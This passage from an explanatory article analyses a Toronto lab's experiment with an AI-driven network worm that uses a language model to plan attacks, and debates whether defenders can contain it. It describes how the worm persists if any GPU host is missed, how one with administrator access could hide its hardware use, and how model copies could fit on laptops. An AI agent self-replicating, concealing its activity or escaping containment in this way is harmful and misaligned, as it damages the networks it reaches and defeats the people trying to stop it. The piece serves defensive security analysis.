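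That can't be true of every subset. If defenders disconnected all the machines that ran the model, the remaining copies could no longer plan attacks unless they reached a model outside the network. The experiment's scenario included such a model, running on computers the worm had supposedly infected earlier, so defenders would also have to block connections to those computers.

They would also have to find every GPU machine. With five of them and a 90% chance of finding each, the probability of finding all five is

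0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. One that they missed could keep the worm going, though more slowly. The shared pool allowed each run about ten requests at a time, and a single A100, one of the GPU models in the test, handled about three. If requests to the model set the pace, a worm with one such GPU left would work at roughly a third of its previous speed. Defenders could use that time to search for the last machine.

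A GPU that suddenly runs at full load is easy to notice in an office, but may not be in a busy research cluster. Disconnecting a whole cluster would stop everyone's legitimate work. Guan and colleagues add that a worm with administrator access could hide its use of the hardware.

Suitable hardware is also becoming more common. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and that most of them could run the worm's model. CleverHans Lab, the Toronto group behind the worm, points out that consumer devices can increasingly run language models too. At 4 bits per weight, the 27-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues tested would take up 13.5 gigabytes. It would fit in the memory of a well-equipped laptop and take 18 minutes to transfer on the connection in the earlier example. Air and colleagues did not report how well the model would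 replicate from a laptop.

### Whether agents can outrun containment

Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, argues in The Star that a single software fix, which stopped earlier worms, no longer protects against an adaptive one. He says that "you have to have a perfectly secure system", which he considers infeasible today. The experiment supports his first claim, because repairing one flaw would have left the worm with many others to exploit, and it could use new ones within weeks of their publication.

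The second claim sets a stricter standard than containment requires. Defenders can leave some weaknesses open and still make an outbreak shrink if they block enough routes of infection and disconnect infected machines quickly. But an outbreak that dies out may still destroy data on the machines it reached, so Papernot's standard may be the relevant one for a hospital or a power station.

Other experts focus more on what the worm needs. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido, told TechTarget that "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also maintains that segmentation, revoking credentials, isolating machines and repairing flaws still interrupt the worm's spread. These inferences are plausible because all four methods work regardless of the agent's code. But the Toronto network had none of them, so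 the experiment can't show how much they would have reduced the 20.4 infections. Wilkes also admits that large companies often have exceptions, old systems and unmanaged devices.

David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not on the team, told Mogensen that the same AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses. This could reduce the number of vulnerable machines, but only if owners install the repairs before an agent arrives.

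On present evidence, Papernot's side has the better case about methods that recognise particular code or a particular attack, and the other side about methods that restrict routes, credentials and computing power. The other side's case depends on agents remaining slow and needing uncommon hardware. Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as hardware and models improve. If a future worm worked ten times as fast, it would reach half of the same network in twelve hours instead of five days. The intruders at Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.
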